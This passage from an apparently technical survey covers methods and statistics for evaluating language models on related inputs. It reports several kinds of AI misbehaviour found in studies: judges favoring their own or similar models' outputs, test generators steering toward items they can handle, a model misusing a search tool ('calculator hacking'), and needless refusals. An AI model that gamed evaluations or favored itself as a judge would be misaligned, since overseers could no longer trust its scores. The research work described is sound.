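Recorded neighbors are also poor at showing which fact changed an answer. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year. It predicted the opposite for a divorced Black woman whose other recorded features were the same. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left out something that mattered. To find out whether race, marital status or the combination was responsible, the evaluator needs neighbors that differ in only one of the two, and someone has to write them if the table lacks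 them.

### Finding neighbors among texts

Most prompts don't come with a table of features. An earlier paper led by Mayne, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), used tables because it is hard to measure whether a change to free text is as small as possible. An evaluator can still search a collection for the most similar text in which a chosen fact is different. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) proposed this as an alternative that needs fewer resources than writing an edit for every input.

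In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on job applicants' statements, interviews with nurses and medical forum posts. They first specified how facts such as gender, education and experience influence one another, then had GPT-4o write a text from each set of facts. To make a reference neighbor, they changed one fact, updated the facts that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same outline and fictional author. They then tested how well each approach estimated the resulting change in a target model's prediction.

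The average error (0 is perfect) was 0.55 when a language model edited the original text and 0.34 with the best search method. That method measured similarity with a model trained on the same prediction task. Searching with general-purpose text embeddings gave an error of 0.49, so much of the advantage came from fitting the similarity measure to the task.

The comparison favors searching in one respect, because the candidate texts and the reference neighbors came from the same process. In earlier work on restaurant reviews, where people had written the reference edits, model-written edits did better than searching. Searching's advantage here was also smaller when GPT-4o was the target model (0.48 against 0.58). The result shows that existing texts can be useful neighbors, but GPT-4o wrote all the texts used here, so the result doesn't show how well searching would work on texts by real applicants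 or patients.

### Real conversations

Chat logs can supply realistic inputs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, took most of their seeds from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, but had a model write the neighbors. In one conversation, a user asked for an explanation of code that included a function with parameters named "max" and "min". Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in one of 30. The real conversation revealed a failure that few evaluators would have thought to test, but finding its cause still required a written edit.

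WildChat contains large families of almost identical prompts, mostly from programs that fill in a template. Karvonen and colleagues kept at most five prompts from each group with the same opening. An evaluator looking for recorded neighbors might want to keep more of these prompts, but they cover only a few narrow uses.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI sampled logged conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations. These inputs count as related because users really sent them, even if they don't resemble a particular seed. Because they come from real use, they are suitable for estimating how often a model will misbehave.

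In 13 cases where the rate of some type of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction in 12, compared with seven for a set of prompts chosen for their difficulty. But the simulation's estimates of GPT-5.4's exact rates were no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model calls a search tool as if it were a calculator. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, apparently because the simulated environment didn't match the real one closely enough. The logs also excluded business accounts, programming interfaces and conversations with attached files, so the estimates are less informative about those uses.

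Outside researchers can't usually see such logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 WildChat conversations in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The predicted rates were typically within a factor of about three of the real ones, which is useful when the rates range from very rare to common. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure involving tool use and longer tasks than for the rest. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of those sampled have only one or two user messages, so they contain few of the long tasks that people now give to agents.

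## How the model that writes the tests biases the result

Recorded cases exist for only some tasks, so evaluators often have a language model write the related inputs. That model's weaknesses and habits affect which inputs the target model is tested on. If the model that writes the inputs is also one of the models being compared, the test may favor it. Self-bias is the advantage a model gains on tests it wrote or scored.

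### Four ways a generator distorts a test

A model that writes test inputs may avoid those it can't handle. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025; not the team that devised the NCB score) had three models write texts in Bemba, a language of Zambia, for a translation test. When a model also had to supply an English translation, its Bemba texts were easier to translate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on an automatic measure, where lower is better, fell from 8.49 to 2.73, while the other two models' scores fell by only 0.57 and 0.18. The researchers conclude that models steer toward texts they can translate. But Gemini also tended to get stuck repeating words, and its score may have fallen partly because it did this less when it had to translate the text.

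A generator also has a habitual style, which can become extreme in a language it knows poorly. In Aymara, a language of the Andes, Gemini wrote a text about cell phones that repeated the word "lurawinak" dozens of times. When Gemini translated its own text, it replaced the repetition with "carrying out various other activities", and a translator that copied the repetition would have scored worse.

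Some generators refuse to reword questions on certain topics. When Lunardi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to reword benchmark questions, it refused 31, which typically contained explicit language or other content that triggered its safety mechanisms. These were only about 0.06% of the questions, too few to change an average. But if 60 of the questions were about drug overdoses and all 31 refusals were among them, half of that topic would be missing, and dangerous answers to the missing questions would barely affect a model's overall accuracy. The gap could be much larger in a safety evaluation, where most seeds are sensitive.

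The model that writes the tests can also label an input as related when its meaning has changed. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had a model restyle patients' questions. It turned "What are some healthy ways for me to manage my eating disorder?" into "How can I control my food intake?" Unless the rest of the prompt mentions the disorder, the second question could come from someone who wants to diet. An evaluator who treats the rewrite as a change of style will count a sensible change in the answer as a fault.

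*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on pairs of conversations in which one conversation contains a planted flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs, and another model checked that the flaw was there. When the flaw was meant to be a disorganized answer, 130 of 174 pairs failed the check, mostly because the answer was clear. No pair with an unnecessary refusal failed. The check removed mislabeled pairs, but after all the filtering only 30 disorganized pairs remained, compared with 140 refusals. As a result, the benchmark tests judges much less thoroughly on disorganization, the subtler flaw.

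### Each model ranked itself first

Xu and colleagues measured self-bias directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per translation direction, and all three models translated every text. The main results cover translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. The model that wrote the texts also scored the translations from 1 to 6, and the researchers converted the scores into ranks.

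Let θ(i, j) be the average rank of model i on the test made by model j, where 1 is best. Then

bias(i) = θ(i, i) − (average of θ(i, j) over the other models j).

A negative value means that a model ranks itself better than its peers rank it.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
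| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

For Gemini, the calculation is 1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457)/2 = −0.261. Each model came first on its own test, so three evaluators each using a different test would have picked three different winners.

A model that ranks itself first isn't necessarily wrong. If we ignore each model's rank on its own test, the three tests together rank Gemini above GPT and GPT above Claude, though some of the gaps are small. Gemini's first place on its own test fits this order, but Claude's contradicts it. The formula uses the other models' rankings as the standard, which may also be biased, so it measures relative favoritism rather than how far a ranking is from the truth.

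#### Writing the test and scoring it

To separate the two roles, the researchers also had an independent program score the translations. In another condition, the models scored translations of human-written texts.

| The model's role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Writes the texts and scores | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Scores only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

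The paper marks the three values in the middle row as significant, meaning that each model's bias was larger when it both wrote and scored than when it only wrote (p < 0.05). This comparison doesn't show whether the bias from writing alone differs from zero, so it doesn't rule out chance as the explanation for Claude's −0.093.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. The bottom row makes this harder to judge, because Gemini and GPT showed more bias when they only scored than when they also wrote the texts. That row used different texts, so the researchers don't compare it directly with the others. The evidence that models favor their own translations when scoring is stronger than the evidence that they favor themselves when writing the texts.

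#### Why the texts might favor their author

The instructions varied the topic, style and length of each text, but in Bemba and Aymara, a model's texts on different topics still resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. The researchers classed about 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT's as degenerate because they were so repetitive. They propose that a model translates its own patterns more accurately and, as a judge, recognizes them and scores them higher.

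Direct evidence for better translation is limited. The published percentages imply that the repetition in Gemini's 89 degenerate texts survived in 77 of Gemini's own translations, 81 of GPT's and 84 of Claude's. Claude wrote no degenerate texts but still had the largest bias in the main experiment, so such repetition can't be the whole explanation.

Filtering for diversity reduced the bias somewhat. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers took the 50 most similar to its other texts and the 50 least similar. When the independent program did the scoring, the bias was smaller on the more diverse set for all three models: −0.170 instead of −0.240 for Gemini, −0.195 instead of −0.296 for GPT, and +0.045 instead of −0.205 for Claude. When the models did the scoring, Claude's bias shrank only from −0.685 to −0.600 and GPT's didn't change significantly, which is unsurprising because choosing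 more diverse texts doesn't change the judge.

These results come mainly from languages in which the models write poorly. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, no bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. On open-ended chat questions, Xu and colleagues report almost no bias in English, which is true of Gemini and Claude but not of GPT, whose bias was −0.205 in English and −0.218 in Bemba.

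### Newer generators, in English

Tang and colleagues found a clear effect when they ranked 21 newer models as judges, first on conversation pairs written by GPT-5.5 and then on pairs written by Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order.

The generator's instructions specified the flaw and its location, so no model's judgment affected the scoring. The advantage must therefore have come from the pairs. A model may more easily spot the kind of flaw it would write. The second ranking used only 107 pairs, with less filtering than in the first ranking, so the exact number of places matters less than the pattern.

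*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform, found that models ranked in the same order on question sets written by three current models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each set had 65 questions based on recent mathematics papers. Gemini's questions were harder for some models, including Gemini itself. A model's habits may affect its questions less when they are based on a published result than in a free conversation, but 65 questions per set may also be too few to detect a small bias.

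### When a different judge reverses the conclusion

To study medical chatbots, Liu and colleagues had three small models answer questions and three judge the answers. The judges decided whether each answer told the patient to seek medical care. One Llama model wrote all the questions and was also one of the answering models and one of the judges.

Two judge models gave opposite results on the same answers. According to OLMo 2, patients who wrote with little detail were told to seek care more often than those who wrote in detail, but according to Qwen2.5, they were told to do so less often. Both differences were statistically significant. Changing the model that gave the answers also affected which differences were significant.

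A significance test accounts for chance in the sample, but it can't detect a judge that consistently misreads one style of answer. Agreement between the judges was very low, with an average kappa of 0.118, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even the pair that agreed most, OLMo and Qwen, contradicted each other. Stronger judges can be much more consistent. When *Beyond Benchmarks* had three current models regrade a set of mathematics answers, the scores of 10 of the 11 models being graded moved by at most 2.3 percentage points.

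#### Do judges favor their own work?

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no overall self-favoritism under blind conditions. They had ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rate their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. Seven models rated their own choices higher on average. But some models' choices were popular with nearly every judge, and some judges were stricter than others. After the researchers accounted for both effects, the advantage for a model's own choices was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

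That figure leaves out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. With them included, the same analysis found an advantage of 0.18 points. An analysis that let the effect differ between judges found no significant average effect across all ten, but the effect varied a lot from judge to judge, so some may favor their own choices while others mark them down.

The models also wrote no text in this experiment, so the judges had no familiar style to recognize, and the result doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues' proposed explanation. Judges did favor choices labeled as their own, giving them an average of about 4.9, compared with 4.5 for those labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them.

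In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models judged written medical answers, and every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges ranked it. Judges also favored answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding this information would do little to remove it.

A model can approve its own wrong answer because it has learned a false claim, which it repeats when answering and accepts when judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline for separating this kind of error from favoritism. It compares how strongly a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how strongly it prefers a similarly capable model's wrong answer to the same question, and counts only the excess as self-preference. Either cause still lets wrong answers pass the evaluation.

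### Can similar models correct each other?

Using a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose that two judges each wrongly accept 10% of the bad paraphrases they see. If their errors are independent, both accept the same bad paraphrase 1% of the time. If each has error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With ρ = 0.56, this comes to about 6%, so the second judge removes less than half of the errors instead of nine tenths.

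The value 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured it for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a standard test of judges. They also calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is now the average correlation between their errors. For these three, the result is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine judges from seven model families and got 2.2, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

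Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models' errors correlated almost equally between Gemini models (0.40) and between providers (0.42). The correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, so adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small judges were less accurate. On the same test, the three frontier judges alone reached 93.3% by majority vote, while the mixed panel of 11 reached 91.5%.

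*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges favor models similar to themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model was right.

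Shared errors are especially hard to catch with tests on related inputs, because these tests look for contradictions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a shared error produces no contradiction if it is internally consistent. If the generator, target model and judge all treat penguins as able to fly, the judge will accept the wrong answer even if the generator writes a good question about penguins.

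#### Do different generators have different ideas?

Several generators may also produce the same tests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time and reported that the answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended prompts, answers from different models had an average embedding similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. They warn that combining models may not produce real diversity.

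Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that Jiang and colleagues overstate the convergence. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and format, which raises their similarity scores even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remained.

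When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, but the answers also included 36 other comparisons. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. An evaluator who asks several models for a flightless bird may get "penguin" from most of them, so asking for less obvious examples may help more than adding another model.

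### Which remedies help

Using several generators is most useful when each model's score excludes the tests that model wrote. Chen and colleagues also found that mixed generators produced more varied questions. A plain average across generators can still be unfair. In the translation study, it would give Gemini, GPT and Claude one favorable test each, while a fourth model that wrote no tests would get none. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing a generator that isn't in the comparison. Xu and colleagues found that their three models ranked three weaker open models in the same order on Bemba, with little bias apart from GPT's toward one of the open models.

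A judge from another model family removes the most direct form of favoritism, but its errors may still match those of the generator or target model. Two model judges, like those that validated paraphrases for ProtectionBench, therefore provide weaker evidence than two independent people. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted labels. This requires some human work, but it shows whether another judge would add useful information.

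Human-written seeds fix the topics, but the generator still determines the wording of the neighbors. The seeds also provide a baseline for judging model-written tests. *SHELF* (2026) cites an experiment in which model-written versions of two reading tests followed the guidelines but were easier for models than the human originals. Model judges might not detect such a problem. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two model judges rated model-written mathematics and physics problems above human-written ones, which could reflect higher quality or preferences the judges share with the generator.

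Evaluators can restrict the generator further. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark on videos of body movement, had Gemini 2.5 Flash fill in fixed question templates and took the correct and incorrect answers from human annotations. Gemini was also one of the models tested, so the researchers removed questions that it and at least one other model could answer without the video. Restricting the generator this way works for questions with a fixed form but would defeat the purpose of an open-ended audit.

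Reporting results separately for each generator takes little extra work if the evaluator already uses more than one. It would show changes like GPT-5.5's fall from second place to seventh, which a combined ranking hides. The report should also list how many items each generator refused and how many failed validation, broken down by topic. If every generator refuses a topic, people have to write the items for it.

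## How much of a neighborhood a test covers

An evaluator can test only part of a neighborhood, even if every neighbor is valid and no generator's habits skew the set. Suppose a pharmacy wants its chatbot to warn about bleeding whenever a customer asks about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Customers can ask this in more ways than anyone could test, so the evaluator has to work out what the tested questions show about the rest.

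### Number, diversity and share

People use "coverage" for three properties of a test: how many neighbors it includes, how much they differ, and what share of the intended neighborhood they represent. A claim about the whole neighborhood depends on that share. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats the three separately. More items make small differences easier to detect, and more varied items reduce the risk that a shared quirk affects the whole result. Evaluators should also consider whether the items span the relevant tasks.

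A large and diverse set can still leave out a kind of case. Suppose the evaluator writes 200 versions of the pharmacy question that vary in length, tone, grammar and the customer's reason for asking. The set would score highly on a diversity measure, such as Chen and colleagues' generality score. But every version says "warfarin", while many patients say "Coumadin", a brand name, or "my blood thinner". A chatbot that recognizes the danger only from the word "warfarin" would pass all 200 tests and fail these patients. Six plain, nearly identical questions, two for each term, would expose the fault.

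To estimate the share, the evaluator must first define the full neighborhood and how to count it. If 70% of customers write "warfarin", the 200 questions cover 70% of the traffic but only one of the three names. Scale Labs, writing about tests of search systems, recommends dividing requests into groups with similar meanings and reporting a result for each, because otherwise the most common type of request dominates the average.

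### Testing every pair of values

Gaps are easier to see if the evaluator names the dimensions on which neighbors can vary and lists the values of each. The pharmacy might list three names for the drug, three kinds of asker and three styles of message, which makes 27 combinations. Pairwise testing, a standard technique in software engineering, picks a smaller set in which every pair of values from different dimensions appears at least once. Here nine questions are enough:

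| Name for the drug | Who asks | Style of message |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | Patient | Short |
| Warfarin | Relative | Misspelled |
| Warfarin | Nurse | Long |
| Coumadin | Patient | Misspelled |
| Coumadin | Relative | Long |
| Coumadin | Nurse | Short |
| Blood thinner | Patient | Long |
| Blood thinner | Relative | Short |
| Blood thinner | Nurse | Misspelled |

For example, "Coumadin" appears once with each asker and once with each style. Nine questions is the minimum, because there are nine pairs of name and asker and each question contains only one of them. A fourth dimension with three values, such as language, would raise the number of combinations to 81, but nine questions could still cover every pair.

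Nine tests are enough only if each failure needs at most two particular values at once. If the chatbot fails only when a patient misspells a question about a "blood thinner", all nine tests miss it. A failure in the last row doesn't show whether the name, the asker, the spelling or some combination caused it, so the evaluator has to change one value at a time to find out. The grid also can't reveal a dimension that nobody listed, and it doesn't estimate how often customers will see failures, because it gives nurses as much weight as patients.

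### Why ten neighbors are not ten independent tests

Neighbors of the same seed tend to pass or fail together. If the chatbot hasn't learned that ibuprofen and warfarin interact, it will probably fail on most rewordings of the question, and the tenth failure adds little information to the first nine. An evaluator who treats all ten as independent will overestimate how precise the result is.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They measure it with the intraclass correlation ρ, which here is the share of the variation in scores that lies between seeds rather than among neighbors of the same seed. Two neighbors of one seed are no more alike than two unrelated tests when ρ = 0, and they always have the same result when ρ = 1, in which case testing ten neighbors gives no more information than testing one.

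With m neighbors per seed, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent tests by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the formula. If each result has variance v, the sum of m independent results has variance mv. If the results instead have pairwise correlation ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρv, which brings the variance of the sum to mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

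Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be equally informative. Suppose an evaluator has 100 seeds with 10 neighbors each, and ρ = 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 1,000 tests carry the information of 1,000/6.4, or about 156. If the model passes 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 6.3 percentage points, not the 2.5 that 1,000 independent tests would give. (The effective number of judges on a panel comes from the same formula.)

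Smaller correlations also reduce how much a test covers. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of the people that models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was only 0.258, but the 2,400 answers still gave only about as much information as 407 independent ones.

#### Measuring the effect on real benchmarks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a method that doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average score. Let n be the number of questions, s̄ the average score, and s(i,c) the score on question i in cluster c, where a cluster is a group of related questions. Then

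(clustered standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (1/n²) × Σ [s(i,c) − s̄][s(j,c) − s̄],

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If two related questions both score above average or both score below it, their product is positive and the standard error grows.

Miller applied this to Anthropic's models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. Squaring the ratio of the two gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones, and ρ was about 0.28. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%. The correlation therefore has to be measured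 for each kind of neighbor.

The correction also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the pharmacy cares only about 100 particular questions, it has already tested all the seeds that matter, and differences between them add no uncertainty. But most evaluators want to generalize to new questions, and in that case the differences do add uncertainty.

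To compare two models on the same neighbors, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the clustered standard error from these differences. Some seeds are hard for both models, and the subtraction cancels that shared difficulty.

### More seeds or more neighbors

For a fixed number of tests, more seeds give a more precise average. With 1,000 tests and ρ = 0.6, the options compare as follows:

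| Seeds | Neighbors per seed | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.6 | 625 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 | 156 |
| 20 | 50 | 30.4 | 33 |

With 100 seeds, the effective sample size can't exceed 100/ρ, or about 167, however many neighbors an evaluator adds. Adding ten more neighbors to each seed raises it only from 156 to 161. Using the same 1,000 extra tests on 100 new seeds doubles it from 156 to about 312.

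New seeds usually cost more, though, because someone has to find them and check them, while a model can write neighbors cheaply. If preparing a seed costs k times as much as adding and running one neighbor, the most precise average for the money comes from about

m = √[k(1 − ρ)/ρ]

neighbors per seed. With k = 20 and ρ = 0.6, that is about four.

A third way to use the budget is to run the same neighbor again, but this also has a limit. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. More repeats can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because repeating a question doesn't show how the model does on others.

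These calculations apply to estimating an average across seeds. An evaluator who wants to know whether rewording one particular seed changes the answer needs many neighbors of that seed. Comparing a targeted edit with a baseline edit also requires at least two neighbors per seed.

### What zero failures show

Suppose the pharmacy draws 300 questions at random from its customers' messages about the two drugs, and the chatbot gives the warning every time. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

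For n independent tests without a failure, the upper bound is approximately 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report operations without complications. The rule shows why clean results are weak evidence about rare failures. If the chatbot omitted the warning once in 1,000 replies, 300 tests would have a 74% chance of missing the problem, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 tests.

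Tests that find no failures can still be strong evidence about common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers an evaluator who wants to know whether a model's rate of harmful answers is 1% or 0.5%. No failures in 520 independent tests favor the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favors the lower rate by only about 1.3 to 1.

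#### When the neighbors are clustered

The 3/n rule assumes independent draws. Applied to 1,000 neighbors from 100 seeds, it gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which is too low if neighbors fail together. Using the effective sample size of 156 gives 1.9%, but Kaur warns against this because 156 isn't a count of actual tests. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ from seed to seed. With ρ = 0.6, it gives about 1.2%.

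An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a run without failures, though, because every score is the same. They have to take ρ from an earlier test or assume a value. A safer bound treats each seed as a single trial that fails if any of its neighbors fails. If none of 100 independent seeds fails, the upper bound is about 3%, whatever ρ is.

Evaluators also have to make clear what they counted. Kaur describes the model card published with Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response that evaluators judged more harmful than a refusal. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a failure rate per prompt but not per response, and the per-response rate is closer to what users experience.

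#### Only for the distribution sampled

The bound applies only to questions from the same source as the tests. If all 300 questions had said "warfarin", the evaluator could conclude nothing from them about customers who write "blood thinner". The chatbot could fail on every "blood thinner" question, and testing 3,000 more "warfarin" questions wouldn't reveal it.

Kaur compared two collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, prompts within the collections scored 0.18 to 0.19 against one another but about 0.06 against the real messages. The collections therefore don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble deliberate attacks, which this comparison didn't measure.

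### Average failures and worst failures

As with paraphrases, random sampling estimates how often a model fails, while a search looks for its worst failures. The chess study by Fluri and colleagues compared the two approaches on rotated and mirrored boards. Instead of generating positions at random, a genetic algorithm repeatedly altered and recombined them to make the gap between ratings as large as possible. The table shows how often each method produced a gap above a given size, with ratings running from −1 to 1:

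| Gap larger than | Random positions | Genetic search, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

The researchers report that the search found up to nine times more failures than random sampling, which matches the first run's rate of 0.09% for gaps above 0.75. The multiple varied between runs, as expected for such rare events. For gaps above 0.05, random sampling found more failures than the search, so the search was better only at finding severe failures.

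They found a similar contrast with a model that predicted whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact from a case rarely changed the prediction, but paraphrasing the fact the model weighted most heavily changed half of its "no violation" predictions.

Some test sets mix the two approaches. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) has 315 seeds with four edited variants each, and its developers kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed on it in four attempts. This makes the test harder, so a model's failure rate on it will probably be higher than on a random sample of such edits.

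A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret because it may have covered the wrong inputs. Kaur recommends measuring how often the same search succeeds on a model known to have the failure. For example, someone could train a chatbot to omit the bleeding warning for one unusual phrasing and see whether the search finds that phrasing. Kaur also counts a whole search as one trial, even if it involved 100 prompts, because each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones.

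### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how close a model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behavior. A query with a probability of 0.1% will usually look safe when tested once, but a widely used model may receive a great many such queries.

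Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high these would go in a larger set. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that −ln p(n) tends to shrink by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold, once n is large enough. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 exceeds 0.01% and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.1%:

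| One query in | Elicitation probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% | 9.21 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% | 6.91 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% | 5.18 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% | 3.89 |

Between the two measured rows, −ln p falls to 75% of its previous value. Applying the same factor twice more gives a forecast that one query in 100,000 will produce the behavior at least 2.1% of the time. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest scores instead of two points.

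Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 900 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

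Even with a margin of a factor of ten, a forecast can still distinguish a failure that will probably never occur from one that will occur often. The forecast requires either the model's probabilities or many repeated responses to each query. It also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so it can't predict what happens when users find a new kind of request.

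The researchers sampled their queries independently, so using the method on neighborhoods would need extra care. If the ten highest probabilities all came from paraphrases of one seed, the forecast would mostly describe that seed. Drawing one neighbor from each of many seeds would avoid this.

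## Failures outside the chosen neighborhood

Suppose the pharmacy's test questions are valid, include every name for warfarin and come from enough different customers. The chatbot could pass them all and still harm someone. It may give the same wrong answer to every question, or fail only in a setting that none of the questions includes. Training on some other subject may have changed its behavior in areas nobody thought to test. Its developers may also have trained it on questions like these, which would make passing them weak evidence of how it behaves on anything else.

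### Wrong in the same way every time

If the chatbot has wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, it will give that answer however a customer words the question, and so pass an invariance test. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 more sampled answers all mean the same thing.

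Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A consistency check misses self-consistent errors, so it misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

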